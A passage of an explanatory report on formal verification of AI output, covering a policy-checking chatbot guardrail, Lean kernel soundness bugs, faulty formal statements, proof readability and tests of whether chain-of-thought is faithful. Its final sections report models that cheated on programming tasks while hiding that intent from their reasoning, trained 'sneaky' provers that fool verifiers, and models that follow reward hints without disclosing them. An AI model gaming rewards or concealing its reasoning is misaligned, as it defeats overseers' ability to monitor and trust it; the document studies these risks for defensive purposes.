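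Generated scenarios then test whether the rules are right, and sample questions with answers test whether the service translates ordinary language into the right variables. Next, the customer freezes a version of the policy and connects it to the chatbot. From then on, language models translate each conversation into values for the variables, and the service checks these values against the rules.

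Suppose a policy gives parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months. It might have variables for full-time work, months of service and eligibility. A chatbot tells an employee that she can take leave because she has worked there for two years. This answer assumes that she works full time, and the service is designed to point out such unstated assumptions. It can also report that an answer is valid or contradicts the policy, and list the rules and values behind that result. Other possible results are that the translation is ambiguous or the problem is too complex.

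If the policy's only formal rule is that full-time employees with 12 months' service are eligible for leave, the answer that an employee can take leave after six months doesn't contradict it. The formal rules must also state that nobody else is eligible, which a human reader would take for granted.

The application receives these findings and can send the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the customer for missing information. The service does not block answers itself. Unlike VeriCoT, whose language model looks for new premises during each check, the service uses rules that people can review in advance. This makes the premises more reliable but limits the service to topics that the policy covers.

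A verdict of "valid" also applies only to the parts of an answer that the variables capture. In an AWS example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". That figure is a maximum rather than an average, and the announcement describes no test behind it. Recognizing correct answers is also different from catching wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a checker that approves everything recognizes all 90 and misses all ten errors. The announcement also promises mathematically rigorous guarantees, but according to the service's documentation, accuracy depends on how well language models translate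 each conversation into the policy's variables.

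## What does a checked proof guarantee, and which errors can it miss?

When a correct proof checker accepts a proof, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. However long the proof is, the checker will catch a lemma applied to a case it doesn't cover, a skipped case or a wrong sign, like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts. But the guarantee covers only the formulas, so readers still have to trust the checker, the translation into formulas and the truth of the premises.

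### Why the kernel is small

A proof assistant such as Lean is a large program, and any part of it may contain bugs. Its designers limit the damage by letting only the kernel accept proofs. A tactic can use any method to search for a proof, but it has to pass a complete proof to the kernel in a very simple language. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel rejects an invalid proof even if faulty automation produced it, so users don't have to trust the automation.

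A bug in the kernel is more serious. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the report of a large collaboration in algebra, defines a soundness bug as one that lets a user prove false statements. In practice, a user can exploit it to make the kernel accept a proof of False, a formula that no consistent logic can prove and from which every statement follows.

One precaution is to check the finished proof again. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which proves theorems about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, used a tool that reads the compiled library and runs Lean's kernel on every declaration in a separate process. This finds declarations that bypassed the kernel, but it can't find faults in the kernel because it uses the same kernel. To find those faults, users need an independent checker such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming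 language, Rust.

The team also ran a script that traces every declaration back to its axioms and fails if it finds any beyond Lean's three standard ones. An extra axiom can let a bad proof pass even if the kernel has no fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example. Lean accepted a very short, invalid proof of the theorem because a function for cutting up text did not match its logical definition when it ran. The proof used native_decide, a tactic that accepts the result of running compiled code. Using this tactic means trusting the compiler as well, and the proof's list of axioms shows this dependence.

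A file that uses Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof still runs without an error code. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) connected a training program to Lean and therefore had to make the program count such files as failures.

Even a perfect kernel depends on the consistency of the logic it implements. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than standard set theory. By another theorem of Gödel's, a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so we always have to trust some theory without a complete proof that it is consistent. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved theorem is true if a computer can check each of its instances. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has this form. If it were false, a computation could confirm a counterexample,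 and the theory could prove that the counterexample was correct. A theory that also proved the original claim would be inconsistent. For other kinds of theorem, the theory must also be sound.

### Five soundness bugs in one summer

No one has found a contradiction in Lean's logic, but between July and September 2026 people found at least five soundness bugs in the software that implements it. The table summarizes the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and its release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Comparator checks an untrusted proof in a separate process, and lean4lean is another checker.

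| Fixed | Fault | Found by | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | stray variables allowed in certain definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator not affected |
| 28 July | some arguments escaped type checking | Ramana Kumar | comparator affected, current nanoda not affected |
| 14 September | the result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda caught both known exploits |
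| 14 September | a check on the use of proofs as data could be skipped | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably not affected |
| 14 September | a memory counter could overflow | OpenAI's internal models | kernels that don't use Lean's runtime not affected |

The second bug was found through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1 from any positive whole number. On 25 July Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof contained an invalid expression in a place that Lean's kernel did not inspect. nanoda did inspect it, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug and accepted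 the expression. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

Independent checking worked in that fooling both programs took two different bugs. But lean4lean had copied the relevant part of Lean's kernel, including its fault, and nanoda shared one of the September faults. Neither checker would have caught everything, and users also need current versions of both.

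These exploits require deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a mathematician who writes an honest proof. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a person or program with an incentive to get it accepted by any means. The Lean Language Reference recommends extra precautions for proof competitions with large rewards, proof marketplaces and unaligned AI. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment and gives it to the comparator tool together with the proposed proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, success guarantees that the proof is of the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes Lean's kernel. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but the sandbox that isolates the untrusted proof still has to work.

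### Certificates from solvers

SAT and SMT solvers have to be fast, which makes them complicated and therefore hard to trust. A solver can address this by giving evidence for each answer. If it reports that a formula is satisfiable, the evidence is a combination of truth values, which a checker substitutes into the formula. If it reports that no combination works, the evidence has to be a proof.

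The four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c" can't all be true, and a certificate of this needs only two lines, the new clause "a" and then a contradiction. To test the first line, a checker sets a to false. The first clause then requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false, so a must be true. With a true, the last two clauses require c to be both true and false, which is the contradiction. The checker doesn't need a record of how the solver found "a", and it doesn't have to search. DRAT, the format used for the pigeonhole proofs, works this way.

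In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) show how useful such evidence is when nobody has read the solver's code. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a complete SMT solver for formulas about equality. At one stage, the solver could treat "true" and "false" as equal, so it reported some satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable. The model corrected bugs like this once it had an input that produced a wrong answer. To find such inputs, Janota and Olšák had the model generate random formulas and compare its solver's answers with an established solver's.

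The finished solver solved 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for Z3. It exports a Lean proof when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, but Lean confirmed only 285 of 4,169 exports, or about 7%. Most of the others failed because an automatic tactic could not complete a step or Lean ran out of time. Janota and Olšák found no erroneous proofs, but a user would still have to trust the solver for the remaining 93%. The exported files restate the problem's constraints as Lean axioms, so if the export program adds or changes one, Lean could confirm a contradiction that isn't in the original problem.

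### A provable statement with the wrong meaning

A bank might want a proof that a withdrawal never leaves an account overdrawn. Its programmer writes that for all natural numbers *balance* and *withdrawal*,

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0.

Lean accepts this statement with a very short proof. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the theorem is true even if the bank pays out $3 from an account with $2. With integers, which include negative numbers, the statement would be false, and the failed proof would show that the program needs to check the balance first. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes checkers for this and similar conventions, such as 2/0 = 0.

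*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in quantum complexity theory, lists several other ways to prove the wrong thing. A theorem may assume its own conclusion as a hypothesis, or a definition may contain an unproved step. A claim that something exists may be proved only for a trivial case. In April 2026 the team found that part of their proof was missing and that Lean's placeholder for missing proofs was among the axioms. They then made the build fail whenever an unexpected axiom appears. This catches a missing proof but not a wrong statement.

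*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations of mathematical statements into Lean keep their meaning. Of the translations by the paper's own agent, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and kept their meaning according to a language model. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap to translation errors. In some other cases, the language model had rejected a faithful translation. Giving the agent Lean's error messages raised both rates, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled had the wrong meaning.

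The gap was smaller for the other seven systems, and only 1.3 points for one of them. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations from two newer models, but a review found real translation errors in only four of them. For the best translators, then, a gap measured this way may mostly reflect the judge's mistakes.

A judge can also accept mistranslations. *Fyan* (2026) re-examined 300 statements from a benchmark for tools that detect mistranslations. It found that 56 of the statements labelled as consistent with the original were inconsistent, and it changed no labels in the other direction. The paper's automatic audit detected 29 of the 56. Across all 300 statements, the audit missed 46 inconsistencies. Each time, its judge detected a difference but classified it as a permitted conversion.

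Benchmarks for provers have similar faults. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in the MiniF2F collection lack necessary information in their English version. In others, the English problem asks for an answer that the formal statement already includes, so the prover only has to confirm the answer, while a contestant has to find it. The paper offers two corrected versions of the collection, one with the answer in both statements and one with it in neither. A prover that scores high on the original can prove the formal statements, but that may be easier than solving the competition problems.

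A statement can also be correct but cover less than a reader expects. A post on kirancodes.me quotes a theorem about a file-compression library: if a file is smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem doesn't cover larger files, or decompressing a damaged file that the library's compressor didn't produce.

### Proving the conclusion but not the argument

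A proof that an argument's conclusion follows from its premise doesn't confirm the steps in between. Suppose someone writes that n is a multiple of 4, so it is a multiple of 8, so it is even. Lean can easily prove that every multiple of 4 is even, but the argument is still wrong because 4 is not a multiple of 8. A strong prover makes this problem worse because it can prove the conclusion without using the faulty step.

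Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that avoids this by checking the steps separately. It finds the first mistake in a proof written in ordinary language as follows:

1. A language model splits the proof into small steps and records what each step assumes and what it adds.
2. The model looks for suspicious steps and writes out exactly what each of them needs to establish.
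3. It translates these claims into Lean, and a second check scores how well each translation preserves the meaning.
4. If the score is high enough, a prover tries to prove the claim, or to refute it if it looks wrong. A failed attempt counts as inconclusive.
5. The system combines the results and reports the first step that contains an error.

The score for meaning is √(P × C) × H, where P and C measure how well the translation keeps the premises and the conclusion, and H is an overall score. If a translation loses one of four premises but keeps the conclusion, P is 0.75 and C is 1. If H is 0.9, the score for meaning is about 0.78. A translation that reverses an implication fails regardless of its score.

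Wang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad problems. Experts had marked the first error in each proof that had one. The table shows how often each version of the system identified that exact step or correctly reported no error.

| Method | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole proof | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, checked in prose only | 73.4% | 71.1% |
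| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system without the small steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Full system with a looser check of meaning | 70.9% | 70.9% |

On 200 university-level problems, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5% with GPT-5.4 and from 61.0% to 69.5% with the smaller model.

On the olympiad problems, the smaller model gained mostly from splitting the proof into small steps, whereas GPT-5.4 gained mainly from the formal checks. But those checks helped only when they tested the right claim. Without the small steps, or with the looser check of meaning, GPT-5.4 did worse than when it simply read the proof.

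The check of meaning is far from reliable. Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements and judged 20 of them unfaithful, but the system had accepted 13 of those 20. Six of the 13 were trivial or empty claims. Of the statements the system accepted, 89% were faithful, compared with the 85% it would have reached by accepting all 135.

### False, or just unproved?

A Lean result can also conflict with a benchmark's label because "false" means different things in the two. Bao and colleagues translated 187 questions from a set of logic puzzles into Lean, which had to accept a proof of the claim if the label was "true" and a proof of its negation if the label was "false".

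| Version of the puzzles | "True" labels confirmed | "False" labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| Unnecessary rule removed | 42 of 42 | none in the sample |
| Essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The puzzles use the closed-world reading, which counts a claim as false if it can't be derived, while Lean uses the open-world reading, which requires a proof of the claim's negation. Removing an essential rule makes a conclusion impossible to derive but doesn't refute it, so Lean confirmed none of the 20 "false" labels in that version. When the facts are contradictory, Lean's acceptance of a label doesn't show that the label is right, because contradictory premises imply both a claim and its negation.

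One solution is to add an axiom that makes underivable claims false, but it can contradict facts added later. In the ProofWriter example, blue people are kind, so an axiom that Erin is not kind would contradict the rest of the theory if the fact that she is blue were added. Bao and colleagues instead use Lean only to confirm "true" answers and leave "false" ones to a simpler program that derives everything it can from the rules.

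### Twenty premises

A checker will accept a proof that Fae is herbivorous from the premises that all cats are herbivorous and that Fae is a cat. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish what Fae eats because the first premise is false. Someone has to check the premises against the world, or at least against a reliable source, as VeriCoT tries to do with a language model.

Translation adds the risk described earlier, which grows with the number of sentences. A system that translates each premise correctly 98% of the time gets all of 20 premises right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) if its errors are independent. To reach 95%, it would have to get each premise right about 99.7% of the time. Errors are often not independent, because one misinterpreted word may cause a mistranslation in every premise that contains it. The probability of getting all 20 premises right can then be anywhere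 from 60%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 98%, if errors always occur together.

An explicit proof reduces the problem somewhat because it shows which premises the conclusion depends on. If the proof uses only three of the 20 premises, a reader needs to check only those three. If errors in the premises are independent, all three are correct about 94% of the time.

### Checking the statement

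One way to find mistranslated statements is back-translation, in which a language model turns the formula back into English and a person or another model compares the result with the original. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this can hide errors. For example, a model given the bank's incorrect formula might well write that the balance after a withdrawal is never negative, which is what the bank wanted. *FormalRx* compares the original with the formula directly and sorts errors into 28 categories, so a person or a model can see what to correct.

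In an equivalence test, a prover tries to show that each of two translations implies the other. This can expose a translation that is too weak or too strong, but it can miss a misunderstanding that both translations share. The prover also has to be limited to simple steps. Any two theorems imply each other, because each can be proved without using the other, so a powerful prover could show that two unrelated theorems are equivalent.

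Simple programs can catch some errors in a statement without analyzing what it means. Some of the checkers in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* look for theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never hold. Others look for risky arithmetic, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. This kind of checker could flag the bank's formula, because nothing in it rules out a withdrawal larger than the balance, but it can't determine whether the formula expresses what the bank meant.

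To confirm that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean has to read it. This is much less work than reading the proof, which has already been checked. A discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes SafeVerify, a tool similar to comparator, which compares a full proof with a short reference file so that reviewers need to read only the definitions and statements in the short file. They can't skip the definitions, since a theorem about "secure" programs is worth little if the definition of "secure" is wrong.

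OpenAI's release of ten mathematical results in August 2026 lists twelve main theorems with their locations and axioms, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reviewer checking the translation therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The release describes the statements as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun when noze wrote about it.

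## Do explicit proofs help people understand what a machine did?

A person can accept a theorem because a kernel has checked its proof, without understanding why the theorem is true. To understand what the machine did, the person has to be able to follow the proof, and the proof has to describe how the machine reached its answer.

### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

MYCIN, an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections such as meningitis. It asked questions about a patient and applied rules of the form "if these findings hold, there is evidence for this conclusion". A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type WHY instead of answering.

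In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN prompts a doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN responds that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, for instance that the organism is rod-shaped, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale up to 1) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal, identifying the organism.

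The HOW command works in the opposite direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established one of the organism's properties, the program cites Rule 27. When asked about another property, it answers that the doctor supplied that one in response to question 11.

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it built a tree during the consultation. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for that goal, and whether each had succeeded. If a rule needed another fact, finding that fact became a new goal below it. The WHY command moved up the tree, and the HOW command moved down. Every rule was made from a few of 60 building blocks, and each block had an English template, so the program could print any rule as a sentence. The tree also recorded why rules had failed, so a doctor could ask why MYCIN had not used a particular fact.

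### What the rules left out

William Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, points out that MYCIN contained the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug collects in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. A doctor needs to know this to judge when stained teeth would be the lesser harm, for example if no other drug would work.

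The rules also didn't show why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order. One rule began with the conditions that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The age condition kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but the printed rule made the two conditions look alike. MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcohol before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. A student who read a medical strategy into that order would be mistaken.

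MYCIN's rules were its axioms, and a derivation doesn't justify its axioms. Justifying the rules is difficult because every reason rests on further ones. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already know. A demonstration program therefore linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible.

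Doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. In the 1970s, Clancey regarded such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. His *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) instead describes them as rationales that people construct afterwards, which help others interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

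### Experiments with readers

*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, tested how well people understand proofs in description logics, which are often used for medical vocabularies. One of the proofs derives the false conclusion that amputating a finger means amputating the whole hand. Someone who maintains the vocabulary needs to follow such a proof to find the axiom that caused the error.

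The studies compared proof trees with the same steps written as a series of sentences. The participants in the first study were students who knew some logic. The other participants were recruited online, and most of them had never worked with propositional logic.

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 16 | trees and texts, each short or long | short proofs seemed easier |
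| II | 101 | logic tasks and a general test of reasoning | the general test explained 30% of the variation in logic scores |
| III | 173 | trees and texts, each fixed or interactive | participants preferred trees, but scored no better with them |
| IV | 108 | either trees or texts | average score 2.30 out of 6; no comparison of the formats |

In the first study, participants ranked the four formats from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest). The median rank was 1.5 for short trees, 2 for short texts, 2 for long trees and 3.5 for long texts. Experience with logic had no detectable effect on which format people found easier.

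The third study replaced real terms with invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge. Participants had to choose a valid replacement for a step in the proof, or find the mistakes in a summary of it. Their average score was 2.36 out of 12. If each question had one right answer among six options, guessing would have produced an average of 2. A test this hard can't show much about which format works better, because almost everyone scores badly with all of them.

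The fourth study used simpler proofs, but scores on the general reasoning test no longer predicted scores on the proofs. Alrabbaa and colleagues had planned to compare people of different reasoning ability, so they didn't go on to test the formats. Some online participants may also have hurried, since everyone received the same payment and several finished one of the longer surveys in less than 15 minutes.

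The studies support a preference for short proofs and, among the online participants, for trees, but they do not show that either format improves understanding. No group saw the relevant axioms without the steps in between, so the studies also can't show whether a proof helps more than a list of its premises. Alrabbaa and colleagues propose this comparison for future research.

People who use description logics regularly disagree about which kind of proof is best. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten of them. In one task, six found it easier to follow a proof that eliminates terms from the axioms one by one, one preferred a more detailed proof, and three found no difference. The paper, whose software offers several proof methods, concludes that the best one is often a matter of taste.

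A "short" proof can mean one with few formulas or one with little depth. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) measures a proof's size by the number of formulas in its tree and its depth by the longest path from a premise to the conclusion. Dividing the size by the depth plus one gives a score for how much the proof branches. The proof that Fae is not herbivorous has five formulas and a depth of 2, so its score is 5/3, or about 1.7. A proof that combines four premises in pairs and then joins the two results has seven formulas and a depth of 2. Adding the premises one at a time also takes seven formulas but gives a depth of 3. This second version is easier to read from top to bottom, but a reader can check the two halves of the first separately.

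A fourth measure estimates how hard each step is for a person. This matters because merging steps shortens a proof but makes the remaining steps harder. The paper also reports that three sets of rules can produce substantially different proofs of the same simple conclusion, so the choice of software partly determines what the reader has to understand.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A proof's layout doesn't matter if the proof is too long to read. The mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether it's possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. For example, 3, 4 and 5 couldn't all be red. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that the answer is no, because such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

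The evidence for the first claim is one colouring, which a program can check immediately. The second claim excludes 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. The researchers divided the problem into about a million cases and ran solvers on 800 processor cores for two days. The solvers produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format. A person reading 1,000 characters a minute would need about 380,000 years to read it, at one character per byte.

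A checker confirmed the proof, so people have good reason to believe the result. They can also understand the question and its translation into clauses. Each number has one variable for its colour, and each triple has two clauses, one forbidding three reds and the other three blues. But the proof shows only that every case fails, not why colouring becomes impossible at 7,825 rather than at 5,000 or 10,000. The researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. The certificate makes the proof easier to share but no easier to understand. A shorter proof may exist, as one does for the pigeonhole principle when a proof can introduce new definitions.

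### Shortening machine-written proofs

Training usually rewards a prover when Lean accepts its proof, however long or confusing the proof is. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 IMO has 4,357 lines and 16 times as many characters as the corresponding proof in ordinary language.

Gu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs. A simple program first deletes tactics that have no effect. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects those that no longer prove the theorem, and the process repeats from the shortest valid version. Training needs no examples from people, because a program can measure the length and Lean can check the proof.

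| Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 from MiniF2F | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 87% |
| 75 from PutnamBench | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57% |
| Four by Seed-Prover for the 2025 IMO | 22,665 tokens | 11,737 tokens | about 50% |

The average length of the PutnamBench proofs fell by 45%, less than the average reduction per proof, because the longest proofs shrank least. The system cut one proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The proof of the first IMO problem shrank by 44%, so it is probably still about nine times as long as the version in ordinary language.

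*NanoProof* (2026) removes unnecessary tactics to make proofs easier to read. In one training run, this simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the best open-source entry in a competition to shorten 60 Lean proofs and reduce the computation needed to check them.

### Is a shorter proof a clearer one?

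Removing a tactic that does nothing makes a proof clearer without losing information, but other ways of shortening a proof can hide its main idea. Gu and colleagues found that some shortened proofs ran much more slowly because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a single command that tries every case. Such a proof is quicker to read, but like the proof about coloured numbers, it tells a reader only that every case works. When they minimized an estimate of checking time instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared and the others became slightly longer.

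*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that length is a poor proxy for readability. Their system looks for parts of a proof that could stand alone, turns them into general lemmas, proves the lemmas and rewrites the original proof to use them. For example, a proof that A ∩ B = B ∩ A may contain the same few lines twice, once for each direction, and a single lemma can replace both copies.

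A language model scored the results for structure, reuse, readability and two other qualities. On 12 proofs of problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, the system averaged 4.27, compared with 3.96 for a coding agent with ordinary instructions for improving proofs, but it removed fewer words (4.5% against 8.3%). On 96 proofs from PutnamBench, the system scored higher (4.19 against 3.75) and also removed more words.

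These scores depend on a judge instructed to reward useful lemmas, which the system was built to produce. Fu and colleagues compared the judge's preferences with a human review of 28 theorems, and the two agreed on 75% of them, against the 50% expected by chance.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tests whether language models agree with the reviewers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The dataset contains 218 pieces of Lean code that reviewers sent back for revision and later accepted. Six language models scored the accepted version above the first one in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases. Reviewers also care about naming conventions and whether a result fits the library, so agreement with them is only partly agreement about clarity.

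*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared entire libraries instead of single proofs. It counted inline claims, which are facts that a proof establishes along the way and no other proof can use. The three libraries whose contributions people review averaged 0.21 to 0.64 such claims per theorem, while four libraries that AI systems wrote with little human review averaged 0.81 to 3.22. The median proof had 10 to 17 tokens in the human-reviewed libraries and 22 to 49 in the AI-written ones.

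However, the Mathlib community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, and these contain 0.89 inline claims per theorem. People apparently write in this style too when they don't expect anyone to reuse the result. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, meaning that other files can't use them, compared with 14% to 37% in the AI-written libraries. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether any of these measures reflects what reviewers mean by quality.

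A reader who doesn't know Lean needs its proofs translated into ordinary language. Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, use a language model to translate each step of a formal proof and then summarize the steps according to the proof's structure. They compared the results with proofs from an undergraduate textbook, and they describe the method's translations of proofs from a Lean library as highly readable and accurate. But Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, so a wrong word in the English text can mislead the reader even when the proof is correct.

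When proofs are written in ordinary language, too, a model that produces more correct proofs doesn't necessarily produce clearer ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compared pairs of proofs by leading language models and found that most measures of quality were only weakly related to how often a model was right.

### Training a model to convince a checker

Lean can confirm that a shortened proof is still correct, but no such test exists for a solution in ordinary prose. In the OpenAI paper *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make prose solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check by training models against each other.

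Each round of training involves three roles:

- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the latest deceptive ones, and the next round begins. Kirchner and colleagues expected that a solution clear enough for a small model would also be clear to a person in a hurry.

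People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of the provers' training. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The same procedure produced both clear correct solutions and more convincing wrong ones, so a reader who doesn't know which prover wrote a solution can't take its clarity as evidence that it is right.

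OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that people made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as when checking less optimized ones. But training for solutions that are easy to check improved correctness only about half as much as training for right answers alone.

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead. In March 2025, its researchers reported a danger of training the chain of thought itself. They penalized a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it, so its chain of thought described its behavior less accurately even though it looked better to a checker.

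### Which systems compute their answer from the derivation?

Unlike this model's reasoning, MYCIN's explanations came from a record of rules and goals that the program kept as it used them. The WHY and HOW commands read from that record, so an explanation could omit the medical reason for a rule but not the rule itself.

Later systems differ in how much of the answer comes from the derivation.

| System | What determines the answer | What the derivation doesn't explain |
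|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | its rules and the doctor's answers | why the rules are correct |
| Logic-LM, when the translation runs | a solver working on formulas | why the language model chose those formulas |
| ProofWriter, one conclusion at a time | conclusions that the network adds to the theory | how the network produced each conclusion |
| PRover | a network that reads the whole text | how the network reached the answer |

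For the systems in the first three rows, a user can test the connection by removing a premise. If the user removes the axiom that no carnivore is herbivorous from the theory about Fae, a solver can no longer derive that she isn't herbivorous. PRover's network might still give the same answer and attach a different proof.

Editing a proof for readability makes it an even less reliable record of how the machine found it. Even an unedited Lean proof leaves out the failed attempts that came before it. After a program has cut it from 1,097 tokens to 76, it may rely on a different argument from the one the prover found. The theorem is still true, because any valid proof is enough to establish it. The difference matters more when someone wants to know why a program rejected a loan application. If the program relied on the applicant's postcode, a valid argument for the rejection written afterwards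 would not reveal that.

### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Researchers can look for this kind of omission by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, its rate of faithful accounts is 25%, before correcting for answers that would have changed by chance.

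In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models would mention a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in less than 2%. Both tested models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

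This test is better at exposing unfaithful reasoning than at confirming faithful reasoning. A model that mentions the professor may still leave out other influences that nobody tested. It may also mention the hint without having relied on it.

The tests of small open models described earlier altered a written step to see whether the answer changed. They tested whether the model uses its text at all, while the test with hints checks whether the text leaves something out. A model could pass the first kind of test and fail the second if, for example, a hint led it to write a biased argument that it then followed to the answer.

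A theorem prover doesn't remove this uncertainty when it only checks reasoning that a language model wrote. Canoğlu and Qara, whose prover tests a model's steps one by one, don't assume that the accepted steps faithfully explain the model's internal reasoning. They also don't treat a rejected step as false, because the prover checks only the translated formulas.

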